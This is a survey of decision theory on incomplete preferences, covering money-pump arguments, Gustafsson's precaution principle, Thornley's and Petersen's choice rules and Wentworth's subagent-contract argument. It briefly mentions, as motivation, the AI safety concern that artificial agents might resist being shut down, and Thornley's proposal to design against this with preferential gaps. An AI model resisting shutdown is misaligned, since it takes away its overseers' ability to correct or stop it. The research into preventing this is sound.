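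Her rule also protects her in the longer pump if she ignores precaution and predicts her later choices. At node 4 she would take B−, so at node 3 she would take B. She would choose B over A−− at node 2 and over A− at node 1, so she declines the first two offers and takes the clarinet without paying. If her rule were to pick law instead, she would decline all four offers and keep her job. Teddy Seidenfeld and Rabinowicz both discussed tie-breaking rules of this kind in 2000.

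Gustafsson replies that his derivation of precaution assumes nothing about what the agent expects, so its premises are just as plausible when she is certain. He suspects that people find the result puzzling because they think it would be irrational for her to break her own rule. That view would block his argument, but it contradicts Separability. He later argues that abandoning a plan is irrational only if one prefers to follow it.

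This doesn't seem to answer the objection fully. The musician only needs to think that she won't break her rule, not that breaking it would be irrational. Gustafsson allows that a rational choice can depend on what an agent expects to choose later, and backward induction depends on such expectations. If she has good evidence that she will take the clarinet but then takes A−, her prediction was reasonable but false. We don't usually call a person irrational for losing money on a reasonable forecast. So she could accept that agents who don't know how they will choose should be cautious, but deny that the Irrationality of Single Sourings applies to agents who have good reason to be certain.

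Gustafsson could ask why she is so certain, since she has no reason to follow her rule at node 2 if both options are open and she sees nothing wrong with either. But people often predict their own habits correctly without thinking it irrational to break them. A long record of choosing the more musical option would be ordinary evidence that she will do so again.

She may also have a good reason to adopt such a rule. *Choosing how to choose* examines agents who follow maximality and have several probability functions rather than several utility functions. It proves that, under certain conditions, including that the agent has precise opinions about which decisions she will face, maximality rules out picking at random when she applies it to whole strategies for picking. She should instead coordinate how she resolves incomparability across decisions. The reasons for coordinating apply to strategies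 and needn't apply to any single choice. So the musician has a reason to settle on a tie-breaker in advance, but Gustafsson could still be right that ignoring the tie-breaker at node 2 wouldn't be irrational.

### What the other axioms borrow

Gustafsson's arguments for the other axioms would still partly work without Completeness. To defend an axiom, he has to show that every violation of it is irrational. He argues directly against some violations and relies on Completeness to exclude others.

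| Axiom | A violation he argues against directly | A violation he excludes by Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | X ≻ Y, Y ≻ Z and Z ≻ X | X ≿ Y and Y ≿ Z, but X ∥ Z |
| Independence | X ≻ Y, but YpZ ≻ XpZ | X ≻ Y, but XpZ ∥ YpZ |
| Continuity | X ≻ Y ≻ Z, and XpZ ≻ Y for every p | X ≻ Y ≻ Z, and Y ∥ XpZ for every p |

Suppose the musician prefers A to A− but has a gap between a coin toss for A or B and a coin toss for A− or B. She violates Independence, but Gustafsson has no money pump against her unless he assumes Completeness. His direct argument for Continuity is also weaker than a true money pump, because the agent in the first column pays a fixed amount for an arbitrarily small chance of a better prize. She is very likely, but not certain, to lose money for nothing.

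Some violations of Transitivity involve indifference instead of gaps. Someone might be indifferent between a free trip to Austin and a free trip to Boston, and still be indifferent if the Boston trip cost a dollar. Gustafsson runs the Precaution Money Pump again for these cases, with indifference in place of the gaps. Precaution still applies, because it requires only that the agent doesn't prefer Y to X−, whether she is indifferent between them or has a gap. This bears on Raleigh's suggestion that an agent who fits the small-improvement argument could keep Completeness and give up Transitivity. If the pump works, she is irrational whichever of the two she gives up, but if it fails because precaution is unsound, she may be rational in both cases.

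Without assuming Completeness, Gustafsson gives money-pump arguments against cycles of strict preference and, with a further assumption, against cycles of weak preference that contain at least one strict preference. He also gives one for a weak form of Independence, on which an agent who prefers X to Y must not prefer a lottery between Y and Z to the same lottery with X in place of Y. These results don't establish expected utility theory, or even the theory that represents an agent with incomplete preferences by a set of utility functions, because the second theory still assumes Transitivity and the full Independence axiom. Someone who rejects the money pump for Completeness but wants to keep the second theory needs a different defence of both axioms.

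## Choice rules that avoid loss without completing preferences (2015–2023)

In Gustafsson's four-offer pump, the musician accepts a pay cut at the start because at node 4 she might take the clarinet job for $10,000 less, just after turning it down at full salary. A rule that kept her from doing this would remove her reason to accept the cut, without having to settle how the two careers compare.

### Strong Maximality

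Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, proposes a rule for choosing from a single menu of options. Like others who defend incomplete preferences, he doesn't infer complete preferences from the fact that an agent always chooses something.

Bradley also thinks that an agent who may have gaps in its preferences need not satisfy Transitivity. In his example, a teacher knows only a range for each student's scores.

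| Student | Maths | English |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80–90 | 60–70 |
| Bob | 56–65 | 66–75 |
| Carol | 75–85 | 55–65 |

The teacher treats two students as level in a subject if their ranges overlap. She ranks Ann above Bob, because Ann is better at maths and level with him in English. She ranks Bob and Carol equally, because each is better at one subject. Transitivity then requires her to rank Ann above Carol, but their ranges overlap in both subjects. Bradley thinks she may rank Ann higher but doesn't have to.

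He replaces Transitivity with a weaker condition named after the economist Kotaro Suzumura. Preferences are Suzumura consistent if no chain of weak preferences X₁ ≿ X₂ ≿ … ≿ Xₙ ends with Xₙ ≻ X₁. Suzumura proved that preferences have a transitive completion if and only if they meet this condition.

If the teacher has only one prize to give, Maximality lets her give it to Ann or Carol, since she ranks nobody above Carol. Bradley finds this odd, because Ann's presence rules out Bob, and the teacher ranks Carol no higher than Bob. Under his rule, Strong Maximality, the agent first eliminates each option that is strictly worse, by her own preferences, than another available option. She then eliminates anything she ranks equally with an eliminated option, and repeats this step until there is nothing more to eliminate. She may choose any option that remains, which here is only Ann.

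Bradley proves that if there are finitely many alternatives, this procedure leaves at least one option on every menu if and only if the agent's preferences are Suzumura consistent. He also proves that Strong Maximality and ordinary maximality permit the same options when preferences are transitive, as the musician's are. Applied to one swap at a time, Strong Maximality therefore still permits both swaps in Chang's simple pump. Bradley says that Suzumura consistent preferences are not vulnerable to money pumps, but this seems true only of pumps in which the agent's preferences require every step.

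### Remembering what one turned down

To protect the musician, a rule has to connect her choices. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley suggests that an agent with gaps can adopt a policy of never choosing an option she strictly disprefers to one she previously turned down. In the simple pump, she may still give up the law job for the clarinet. The policy then rules out taking the law job at a lower salary, so she stays with the clarinet, whereas Gustafsson's precaution principle would have kept her in law.

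Thornley also proposed a Caprice Rule for such agents, which he adapted from the philosopher Brian Weatherson. The rule lets an agent choose arbitrarily between two options when she has a preferential gap between them, unless she has already turned down something better than one of them.

The policy is less restrictive than sticking to the status quo, because it lets her trade law for the clarinet and then the clarinet for a better-paid law job.

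Thornley argues that the policy never requires an agent to act against her preferences. He assumes that her strict preferences are transitive, that she knows in advance which trades she will be offered, and that she can predict her later choices by backward induction. (A later debate concerns agents who don't know what offers are coming.) The proof for a tree with two choice points goes as follows.

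1. Suppose the agent goes on to node 2. Since she can foresee the results, at least one outcome available there must not be strictly dispreferred to anything she could have had at node 1.
2. Suppose the policy makes her act against a preference at node 2. Then it excludes some outcome Y, because she prefers an earlier option X to Y, and it leaves her with Z, although she prefers Y to Z.
3. By transitivity, she prefers X to Z. So she prefers X to both of the outcomes at node 2, which contradicts step 1.

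The same reasoning extends to larger trees, but step 1 assumes that the musician checks each possible result against everything she could have now. Suppose she can take the law job now, take the clarinet job now, or wait, and that if she waits, the agency will offer her only worse-paid versions of both. Waiting is a mistake, because each later job is worse than one of the current ones. But if she compares waiting with the law job alone, she sees that it might lead to the worse-paid clarinet job, and she doesn't prefer the law job to that. If she compares waiting with the clarinet job alone, she sees that it might lead to the worse-paid law job, and she doesn't prefer the clarinet job to that. An agent who made only these separate comparisons might wait, and the policy would then forbid both of the remaining jobs.

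The four-offer pump raises a similar problem. The agency offers the musician A−, A−−, B and B− in turn, and she keeps A if she declines them all. The policy forbids A−− at node 2, because she has turned down A−, and B− at node 4, because she has turned down B. But at node 1 she hasn't turned down anything yet, so the policy doesn't forbid A−. Suppose she predicts that she will take the clarinet at node 3. Then at node 1 she is in effect choosing between A− and B, and she has a gap between them. Her preferences therefore don't rule out A− either, and she could end up paying $10,000 a year for a job she could have kept for free.

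There are two ways to fix this. One is to combine the policy with Gustafsson's precautionary backward induction. Since the policy rules out A−− and B− at the later nodes, declining the first offer can only lead to A or B. She disprefers neither to A−, and she prefers A to A−. So precaution, which earlier required her to accept A−, now requires her to decline it. The other way is to have her compare whole plans from the start.

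### Dynamic Strong Maximality

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, takes the second approach, motivated by a debate in AI safety. Thornley has proposed using preferential gaps to design artificial agents that don't resist being shut down, and critics have replied that gaps would make such agents pursue dominated strategies. Under Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, a plan is acceptable at a choice point if and only if it meets two conditions.

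- The plan is strongly maximal among the plans still available.
- No other available plan that is strongly maximal at this point was more choiceworthy at an earlier point.

The second condition breaks ties. In the simple pump, the clarinet and the worse law job are both strongly maximal once the musician has given up the better law job. But at the start, the plan leading to the clarinet was acceptable and the plan leading to the worse law job was not, because she could have kept the better one. So the condition requires her to stay with the clarinet.

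In the four-offer pump, the plans lead to A−, A−−, B, B− or A. Only the plans that lead to A or B are strongly maximal at the start, so she declines the first two offers. She may take or decline the clarinet at node 3. If she declines it, she must keep the law job at node 4, because the plan that leads to B− was unacceptable at the start. The table compares what she should do under each approach.

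| Node | Offer | Gustafsson's precaution with Separability | Thornley's policy alone | Dynamic Strong Maximality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A− | Accept | No restriction | Decline |
| 2 | A−− | Either | Decline | Decline |
| 3 | B | Accept | Either | Either |
| 4 | B− | Either | Decline | Decline |

Petersen calls an agent unexploitable if she is immune to forcing money pumps, in which her preferences compel her to accept a sure loss. An agent is opportunistic if she is also immune to non-forcing pumps, so that she never accepts a sure loss or forgoes a sure gain, even where her preferences would permit it. Opportunism is the property that matters, since it implies unexploitability.

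There are separate theorems for myopic, naive and sophisticated agents. Most assume only Suzumura consistency, so they also cover agents with transitive preferences. All assume that every decision tree has finitely many plans and that the agent has precise probabilities in trees with uncertainty.

| Kind of agent | Rule | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | Strong Maximality | Certainty | She is unexploitable. |
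| Naive | Dynamic Strong Maximality | Certainty | She can reach all the strongly maximal outcomes and no others, so she is opportunistic. |
| Naive | Dynamic Strong Maximality | Uncertainty, if the chance of an event doesn't depend on what she plans to do after it | What she finds acceptable later matches what she found acceptable earlier. |
| Sophisticated | Strong Maximality | Trees in general | She may fail to be opportunistic. |
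| Sophisticated | Dynamic Strong Maximality | Certainty | She reaches a strongly maximal outcome. |
| Sophisticated | Dynamic Strong Maximality | Uncertainty, even if chances depend on her later plans | She carries out only strongly maximal feasible plans. |

The theorem for myopic agents covers only pumps that are forcing in the sense that the agent's preferences permit just one option at every choice the pump passes through. Gustafsson's pump includes choices where the agent's preferences permit more than one option, but he calls it forcing because he thinks rationality requires precaution as well as respect for one's preferences. So the theorem doesn't conflict with his argument, and a myopic musician could still decline B at node 3 and take B− at node 4.

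The sophisticated agents use a procedure that Wlodek Rabinowicz proposed in 1995 for handling ties. When an agent can't predict which of several options she will choose later, she splits the problem into versions, one for each option she might choose. She solves each version and picks the solution she likes best. This procedure doesn't guarantee that an agent who uses plain Strong Maximality is opportunistic, because she still compares options locally and can miss what the rest of the tree offers.

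Petersen omits the proofs for resolute agents because they never follow a plan that was worse than another from the start. Dynamic Strong Maximality gets a similar result without requiring an agent to choose against her preferences. Petersen also considers trammelling, the worry that repeated choices under such a rule would make an agent act as if her preferences were complete.

These results show that an agent can avoid dominated plans while keeping gaps in her preferences. They don't establish that rationality permits those gaps, because someone who accepts Gustafsson's premises will reject the tie-breaking condition.

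### Why the past should matter

Dynamic Strong Maximality conflicts with Decision-Tree Separability. If the musician's problem began at node 4, with the law job in hand and one offer of the clarinet at a reduced salary, the condition would permit her to accept. If she reaches node 4 by declining three offers, it forbids her to accept, although she has the same two options. Thornley's policy conflicts with Separability in the same way.

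Gustafsson's reply draws on his case against resolute choice. He finds six versions of resolute choice in the literature and rejects all of them as answers to money pumps.

| Version | What the agent does after adopting a plan | Gustafsson's main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Counter-Preferential | Follows the plan even if she prefers to deviate | It is irrational to choose against one's overall preference. |
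| Revision | Changes her preferences so that she prefers to follow the plan | If she has to change her preferences to escape, the old ones still seem irrational. |
| Constraint | Loses the ability to deviate | People can still deviate from plans they have adopted. |
| Second-Order | Acts on a higher-order preference for steadfastness | This belongs in her overall preferences, which the axioms already cover. |
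| Fine-Grained | Treats keeping to the plan as part of the outcome, and prefers it | Having once adopted a plan is no reason to care about it for its own sake. |
| Conservative | Follows the plan unless she prefers not to | If she doesn't prefer to follow it, nothing is irrational about deviating. |

He has another objection to the Revision and Constraint versions. If an agent can change her preferences or restrict her later choices at the first node, the tree should include that as an extra option. An exploiter could then make the option costly enough that she wouldn't take it, which would put her back in the original pump.

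Gustafsson takes a preference to be a disposition to rank two options if one compared them. Someone who would rank them on comparing them has no gap, even if she hasn't compared them yet. He therefore thinks a defender of gaps would misunderstand what a gap is if she proposed a mild form of revision, in which the musician fills a gap only when she has to choose between the two options. His account also answers Aumann's doubt about preferences over choices that a person will never face. A calculator doesn't store the sum of every pair of numbers, but it has a method for finding each sum, and Completeness requires only a method of this kind.

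A well-known example from the economist Mark Machina supports the Fine-Grained version. A mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which child gets the treat, but she would rather toss a coin than simply choose. Once the coin favours Abigail, she prefers to give Abigail the treat. This new preference seems rational, and it seems to depend on a part of the tree that she can no longer reach. Gustafsson answers that she cares about fairness, so "Abigail gets the treat fairly" and "Abigail gets the treat unfairly" are different outcomes. The musician can't distinguish her outcomes in this way unless she cares about having once turned down a better-paid clarinet job, and Gustafsson thinks it would be irrational to care about that for its own sake.

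The Conservative version is closest to the rules of Thornley and Petersen, since it never requires an agent to act against her preferences. It is stricter in that, if the musician has planned to keep the law job, she must decline the clarinet at node 3. The other two rules let her change her mind there, because they forbid only changes of mind that leave her worse off than she could have been.

Gustafsson accepts that the Conservative version would block his pump if rationality required it, but he argues that it doesn't. In his case, the musician planned to keep the law job and is now considering B− at node 4. When she made her plan, she didn't prefer law to B−, and she presumably left B− out only because she could get B instead. She can't get B any more, so that reason is gone, and he sees nothing irrational in taking B− now. Taking it would show only that she was wrong to decline B earlier,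 at node 3.

A defender can reply that this doesn't show anything wrong with following the rule. At node 4, the musician's preferences don't determine what she should do, so she has to decide some other way. She could toss a coin, choose alphabetically, or go by what she has already turned down. If the first two are acceptable, it is hard to see why the third would be a mistake, and only the third reliably saves her money. Honouring sunk costs is usually a fallacy because it leads people to choose something worse than an available alternative, which doesn't happen here.

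I think this reply shows that an agent may use such a rule, but not that she must. Permission is enough to counter the prediction that capable agents will complete their preferences, because the rule gives them an easy way to avoid losses and none of their preferences gives them a reason to abandon it.

It may not be enough against Gustafsson. If the rule is optional, taking B− at node 4 isn't irrational, so his precaution principle still applies and the pump works as before. Like an agent with a reliable tie-breaker, the musician can answer that she has good reason to expect not to take B−. Gustafsson takes the Conservative version from Rabinowicz, who likewise stressed that it is rational to expect oneself to follow it.

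### Accepting the loss

One can also defend incomplete preferences without a choice rule that considers past choices. *Seeming Incomparability and Rational Choice* argues that an agent who knowingly makes a losing series of choices need not be less rational than one who avoids the loss. The argument starts from three principles that look plausible but can't all be true.

- Comparative Money Pump Principle: where no risk is involved, it is less rational to make a series of choices that one knows will lead to a worse outcome than some other available series than to make a series that one doesn't know to be worse than any other.
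- Sequence-Constituent Principle: if one series is more rational than another, some of the individual choices in them must differ in rationality, in a way that favours the more rational series.
- Rationality-Availability Principle: where only the values of the options matter, one option is more rational than another only if some difference between the options available now favours it.

The musician's careers can illustrate the two situations in which the conflict appears. In the first, she chooses between the better-paid law job (A+) and the ordinary clarinet job (B). If she takes the clarinet job, she can then keep it or switch to the ordinary law job (A). In the second, she chooses between the ordinary law job (A) and a better-paid clarinet job (B+). If she takes the law job, she can then keep it or switch to the ordinary clarinet job (B).

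Both routes can leave her with a choice between A and B. If she got there by turning down A+, taking A gives her a worse version of something she could have had, so the Comparative Money Pump Principle favours B. If she got there by turning down B+, the same principle favours A. Her earlier choice is the same whether she switches or stays, so by the Sequence-Constituent Principle the difference must lie in the final choice. But her final options are A and B in both situations, and by the Rationality-Availability Principle the comparison between them can't favour B in one and A in the other.

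*Seeming Incomparability and Rational Choice* rejects the Comparative Money Pump Principle. If we instead say that a series of choices can be irrational even when no single choice in it is, we need to know what the agent should do at the last step. If the verdict on the series never affects that choice, it has no practical force. If it does, past options matter, which seems to repeat the mistake of someone who finishes a half-built canal only because she has already paid for half of it. The paper allows an agent to use past options as a tie-breaker, as Thornley and Petersen suggest, but denies that rationality can require her to.

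The paper uses a game to explain why a bad result need not involve a bad choice. Two parents with the same preferences each make one decision for their child. The first picks A or B, and the second either keeps that option or swaps it for a slightly worse version of the rejected one (A− or B−). Whatever one parent does, the other can't get a result they would both prefer by changing only their own decision. So if they end up with B− when they could have had B, neither has chosen irrationally. The paper argues that a single person who makes both decisions at different times is in the same position.

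The comparison is less convincing if the two parents can talk beforehand. They could agree that the second parent will never swap, which would prevent the loss with no downside. A single person can usually make such a plan, but the paper stipulates that she can't bind herself to one in these cases. The paper therefore gives a good reason not to call the final choice irrational, but a weaker reason to think that an agent who could have planned ahead did nothing wrong.

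If the argument works, it undermines a different part of Gustafsson's argument than the rules above do. The paper accepts principles close to his Decision-Tree Separability and Rational Decomposition, but rejects the idea behind the Irrationality of Single Sourings, that passing up an option and later taking a worse version of it must be irrational. Without that premise, he can't derive precaution. But this defence doesn't save the agent any money, so it does little to answer whether a capable agent with gaps in its preferences would keep losing.

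### The search for a theorem

Thornley's policy was part of a wider criticism. People who write about AI safety have often said that "coherence theorems" show that an agent that does not act as an expected-utility maximizer is liable to pursue dominated strategies. Thornley reviewed the results they cited and concluded that none shows this.

- The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker and Jeffrey state conditions under which an agent's preferences fit expected utility theory. They don't mention dominated strategies.
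- Dutch book arguments show that certain degrees of belief expose an agent to a sure loss, but they don't constrain what she prefers. Cox's theorem also concerns only beliefs.
- The Complete Class Theorem does concern dominated strategies. It says that a policy for acting on observations is undominated if and only if it maximizes expected utility for some probability distribution that gives every possible circumstance a positive probability. But it assumes complete and transitive preferences.
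- Steve Omohundro's 2007 paper on self-improving AI tried to derive expected utility theory from an agent's lack of vulnerabilities. Thornley thinks it overlooks both Completeness and Continuity.

These results don't establish the claim, but another theorem might. *Let's look for coherence theorems*, a follow-up post, states the claim as a precise conjecture about one-player games. The player doesn't know the state of the world but may get information about it each turn, and the game can have infinitely many turns. The outcome depends on the state and the player's actions. Outcomes are partially ordered, so some may be incomparable. One strategy dominates another if it does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. The conjecture is that a strategy is dominated unless it maximizes expected utility for some probabilities and some utility function that respects the ordering.

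The post disproves this with a game. Nature secretly picks a whole number. The player can refuse to play and get 0, or pick a number herself. If she picks, she gets −1 if the numbers match and +1 if they don't.

Refusing to play is undominated, because any number she picks loses in one state. But refusing never maximizes expected utility. Suppose she values the step from 0 to +1 at a and the step from −1 to 0 at b. If the number n has probability p, then picking n rather than refusing changes her expected utility by (1 − p)a − pb. This is positive whenever p is smaller than a/(a + b). Since there are infinitely many numbers, some must have a probability that small, whatever her beliefs.

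The counterexample's three outcomes are completely ordered, so it shows that avoiding dominated strategies isn't enough for expected-utility maximization even when no outcomes are incomparable. A commenter objected that the definition of dominance is too strict, since it lets a player turn down an excellent bet merely because she could lose. The post's author agreed that the condition might be too ambitious, but saw no obvious way to count a bet as excellent without assuming the probabilities that the theorem is meant to justify.

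The post leaves open whether the conjecture holds for games with a fixed maximum length. According to the post, the Complete Class Theorem proves the conjecture for games with a single turn. That proof presumably requires some limit on the player's options, because the counterexample would still apply if she could name any whole number in one turn.

Even a proof for games of limited length wouldn't establish Completeness, because the utility function in the conjecture only has to respect the player's strict preferences. Like Hammond's theorem, it would show that her behavior fits some completion of her preferences, not that she has adopted that completion.

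## The argument that a divided agent will contract to complete its preferences (2019–2023)

The rules in the last section apply to an agent as a whole. One can also picture an agent with several ends as a committee whose members each have complete preferences and can veto any change. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), the AI safety researcher John Wentworth used this picture to argue that an agent can have gaps in its preferences without being exploitable. By 2023 he had changed his mind. He now thought the members would agree to give up some vetoes, and that this would complete the agent's preferences.

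### A committee with vetoes

The musician's committee has two members, one for each of her utility functions. The first values a point of music at half a point of comfort, and vetoes a move from law to the clarinet. The second values it at two points of comfort, and vetoes the move back. The committee approves a change only if it lowers neither member's utility, so the musician keeps whichever career she has. Wentworth argues that a committee like this can represent any preferences that have no cycles, as long as there are finitely many options. The smallest number of members needed is called the order dimension of the preferences, which is two for the musician.

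In this model, an agent with no preference between two options because of a preferential gap refuses to trade either for the other, whereas Gustafsson and Thornley let such an agent choose either option. Wentworth's committee in effect follows Mandler's status quo rule, which protects it from Chang's money pump.

Wentworth's main example was a financial market. Each trader has a utility function and the market is hard to exploit, but the market's choices depend on its history, which determines who holds the wealth. Suppose Alice and Bob trade peppers and mushrooms, and Alice cares more about peppers. At the same market price of three peppers to a mushroom, the market will accept 25,000 peppers for 10,000 mushrooms if Alice owns nearly everything, but refuse if Bob does. Wentworth saw no strong reason for this dependence on history to disappear. Evolution and competition select against systems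 that waste resources, but usually not against path dependence in itself.

### Passing up certain gains

Another AI safety researcher, Nate Soares, objected that the committee avoids sure losses but passes up sure gains. His *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* (2023) reconstructs an earlier conversation he had with Wentworth. Suppose Alice and Bob's market gets two offers.

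- Alice loses 1 pepper and Bob gains 2 mushrooms.
- Alice gains 3 peppers and Bob loses 2 mushrooms.

Alice vetoes the first and Bob vetoes the second. But if they accept both and Alice then gives Bob a pepper, each ends up with one more pepper than they started with. The musician has the same problem when she sticks to the status quo and refuses the clarinet, which would have been a step toward a better-paid law job.

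Soares thinks that capable traders would find some way to collect such gains, even if they couldn't pay each other. Suppose the market will get one of two offers, with equal probability. Either Alice gains $1,000,000 and Bob loses $1, or the reverse. Whoever stood to lose the dollar would veto either offer on its own, but Alice and Bob can agree beforehand to accept whichever one comes.

Wentworth conceded part of this, but pointed out that the pancreas and the thalamus won't start making deals with each other over energy. He thought that many real systems avoid being money-pumped but do no better than that. Soares agreed that this described existing systems, but disagreed with him about what highly capable ones would do.

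### The pizza contract

In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and David Lorell credit Soares with the counterargument and develop it with the example of two people who have to share a pizza.

| Utility for | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

John and David share a pizza, and from time to time someone offers to replace it with another. Either of them can veto the swap. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John vetoes any move from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any move from anchovy to pepperoni. They could agree to drop these two vetoes. Their joint preferences would then be complete, with sausage first, followed by pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese.

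Whether both gain from this depends on how often each offer comes. Suppose that on 20 evenings they have mushroom and can swap it for anchovy, and on 60 evenings they have anchovy and can swap it for pepperoni.

| Arrangement | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | David's total | John's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 20 | 60 | 0 | 200 | 100 |
| Both drop their vetoes | 0 | 20 | 60 | 180 | 200 |
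| Only John drops his | 0 | 80 | 0 | 240 | 80 |
| John drops his, and David drops his with probability 1/3 (average) | 0 | 60 | 20 | 220 | 120 |

If John and David both simply drop their vetoes, David is worse off because they end up with much less anchovy. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by having the two draw random numbers, when they sign the contract, to decide which vetoes lapse. They set the probabilities so that the expected amount of anchovy stays the same. The only expected change is then from mushroom to pepperoni, which both want.

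Suitable probabilities exist under fairly general conditions. If John drops his veto with probability p and David drops his with probability q, the expected amount of anchovy rises continuously with p and falls continuously with q. The next step is to compare the expected amount when p and q are both 1 with the original amount.

1. If it is lower, as it is here, fix p at 1. At q = 0 there is more anchovy than originally, and at q = 1 there is less. By the intermediate value theorem, some q in between gives exactly the original amount. Here the expected amount is 80 − 60q, which equals 60 when q is 1/3.
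2. If it is higher, fix q at 1 and vary p in the same way.

The contract improves the overall distribution of pizzas, but on any given evening it doesn't get John and David a pizza that they both prefer to the one they would have had. They have anchovy instead of mushroom on some evenings, and pepperoni instead of anchovy on others. The argument therefore relies on something like Stochastic Dominance, the principle that requires an agent to take the right-hand box in Hare's puzzle. Someone who thinks that the agent may take the left-hand box could also say that the pair may keep their vetoes.

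The contract also has to be binding, because whoever loses the draw would like to back out. If David's veto lapses, he averages less than he would have without a contract, and if it stays, John averages less. So the agent as a whole needs some way to keep to a plan that one part of it now regrets. John and David could instead draw again every evening, and over many evenings both would almost certainly gain. But then they would be choosing at random between anchovy and pepperoni, rather than adopting a ranking at the start.

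### Strong incompleteness

Wentworth and Lorell call an agent's preferences strongly incomplete if, for some states A, B and C, the agent prefers B to A but has no preference between C and either of them. In the pizza example, A is mushroom, B is pepperoni and C is anchovy. The musician's preferences are also strongly incomplete, because she prefers the better-paid law job to the ordinary one and has no preference between the clarinet and either job. Any gap that survives a sweetening has this structure. Only gaps that every small change would break are a weaker kind of incompleteness, and Gustafsson counts those as indifference, so one commenter was mistaken to describe preferential gaps in general as weaker.

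The first of the argument's two further steps is that preferences that are not strongly incomplete fit a utility function. Suppose the agent has no preference between X and Y, and prefers Z to X. It must then have some preference between Z and Y, since otherwise X, Z and Y would be a case of strong incompleteness. It can't prefer Y to Z, because it would then prefer Y to X, contrary to the assumption. So it prefers Z to Y. The options therefore fall into groups, with no preference between options in the same group, and the agent ranks the groups from worst to best. Numbering the groups in order gives the utility function.

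The second step is that strongly incomplete preferences are unstable. Some contract would improve the distribution of outcomes by the agent's own standards, so the agent has a reason to change its preferences. It lacks such a reason only if its preferences fit a utility function. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent that avoids dominated strategies must be a utility maximiser.

This is weaker than expected utility theory, since the utility function ranks only states, not gambles. Extending it to gambles would also require Independence and Continuity. A commenter on *Why Not Subagents?* suspected that the commitments that restore Completeness might also undermine Independence. A co-author replied that he hadn't looked into Independence much.

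The contract needn't secure every available gain either. Another commenter considered an agent that gets three times as many chances to trade anchovy for pepperoni as mushroom for anchovy, and set the trade probabilities at 1 and 1/3. If one offer of each kind comes in the right order, the agent gets from mushroom to pepperoni only a third of the time. The reply was that the argument requires only that some improvement exist whenever preferences are strongly incomplete.

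### When the members might not agree

The contract fails if one of the trades never comes up. If nobody will ever offer pepperoni to someone who has anchovy, the pair can't move any probability from mushroom to pepperoni without changing the probability of anchovy. Irreversible choices often rule out a trade in this way. If the musician can never return to law after leaving it, dropping the veto on her departure can't lead to a better-paid law job. Wentworth and Lorell's argument then shows at most that she would be indifferent to completing her preferences.

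The members may fail to reach a deal even when they could gain from one. Commenters pointed out that contracts can take substantial resources to make, and cited the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem. It applies to a buyer and a seller who each have private information about how much they value a good. Under fairly general conditions, no mechanism can ensure that they make every mutually beneficial trade without an outside subsidy. This seems a serious obstacle for two companies, but it is less clear that it applies to one person's ends, unless parts of the person conceal information from each other.

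The members might also object to the bargaining itself. In Raz's example of companionship, a contract that set an exchange rate between companionship and money would destroy some of what one member wanted to protect. A commenter suggested more generally that members might have preferences about the deal-making process, and so might prefer not to combine into a single utility maximiser.

The argument also assumes that John and David agree about which offers are likely. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) studied an agent that acts for several people and seeks a policy that can't be improved for one person without making another worse off. If the people share beliefs about what each policy will lead to, a theorem of John Harsanyi's shows that the agent can maximise a fixed weighted sum of their utilities. But Critch and Russell show that if the people start with different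 beliefs, the weights should change over time in favour of whoever's beliefs better predicted what the agent observed. Wentworth and Lorell had suggested that bets or insurance might rescue their argument when beliefs differ. Critch and Russell's result implies that members with different beliefs could still reach an efficient deal, but that it would not generally give the committee one fixed utility function.

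The argument for the contract therefore looks most convincing for groups of people. One commenter imagined neighbours who keep vetoing each other's building projects. An entrepreneur gets each of them to give up some vetoes with carefully chosen probabilities, and can take a share of the gains if everyone benefits. A single agent's ends have no interests of their own to bargain over, so the case for a contract between them has to come from the agent's preferences over the whole distribution of outcomes.

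### Short-sighted traders who plan ahead

Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge a tension in their model. John and David ignore the future when they trade, since each vetoes any swap that immediately leaves him worse off, but they sign the contract entirely for the sake of future trades. If they looked ahead while trading, John might accept anchovy because he expected to exchange it for pepperoni.

Thornley's main objection was that the veto rule is only one way to choose with incomplete preferences. A far-sighted agent can instead use his Caprice Rule, which compares whole series of trades. If the agent knows it can trade mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni, the Caprice Rule forbids it to keep mushroom, because pepperoni is better than mushroom on all its utility functions. The contract would then bring no further improvement. A short-sighted agent never learns what it missed,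 so the loss gives it no reason to change its preferences.

Wentworth and Lorell had anticipated part of this. They suggested that the foresight might come from outside the agent, from a designer, evolution, or the training process that adjusts an AI system's parameters. Thornley replied that even a far-sighted designer of a short-sighted agent might not be able to reduce the agent's losses by completing its preferences.

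- A+ pump: if it chooses B, it will later get an offer of A+. Choosing A is the mistake.
- B+ pump: if it chooses A, it will later get an offer of B+. Choosing B is the mistake.

Suppose the agent chooses A with probability p, and the two pumps are equally likely. The probability of a dominated result is 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is 0.5 whatever p is, so committing the agent to A or to B doesn't change it. If the pumps instead have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, the designer can commit the agent to always choosing B, but this only reduces the probability of a dominated result to 0.4. To reduce it further, the designer would have to make the agent far-sighted, and then the agent could use the Caprice Rule.

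This doesn't refute the theorem about contracts, because the agent's results can improve without a dominated one becoming less likely. Suppose the pumps are equally likely and the agent tosses a coin at both choices. It ends up with A and B 37.5% of the time each, and with A+ and B+ 12.5% of the time each. If the designer makes it prefer A+ to B and B+ to A, but leaves it to toss a coin between A and B, it gets each of the four outcomes 25% of the time. This distribution is better, although the probability of a dominated result is still 0.5. The new preferences fit a utility function that gives A and B equal utility.

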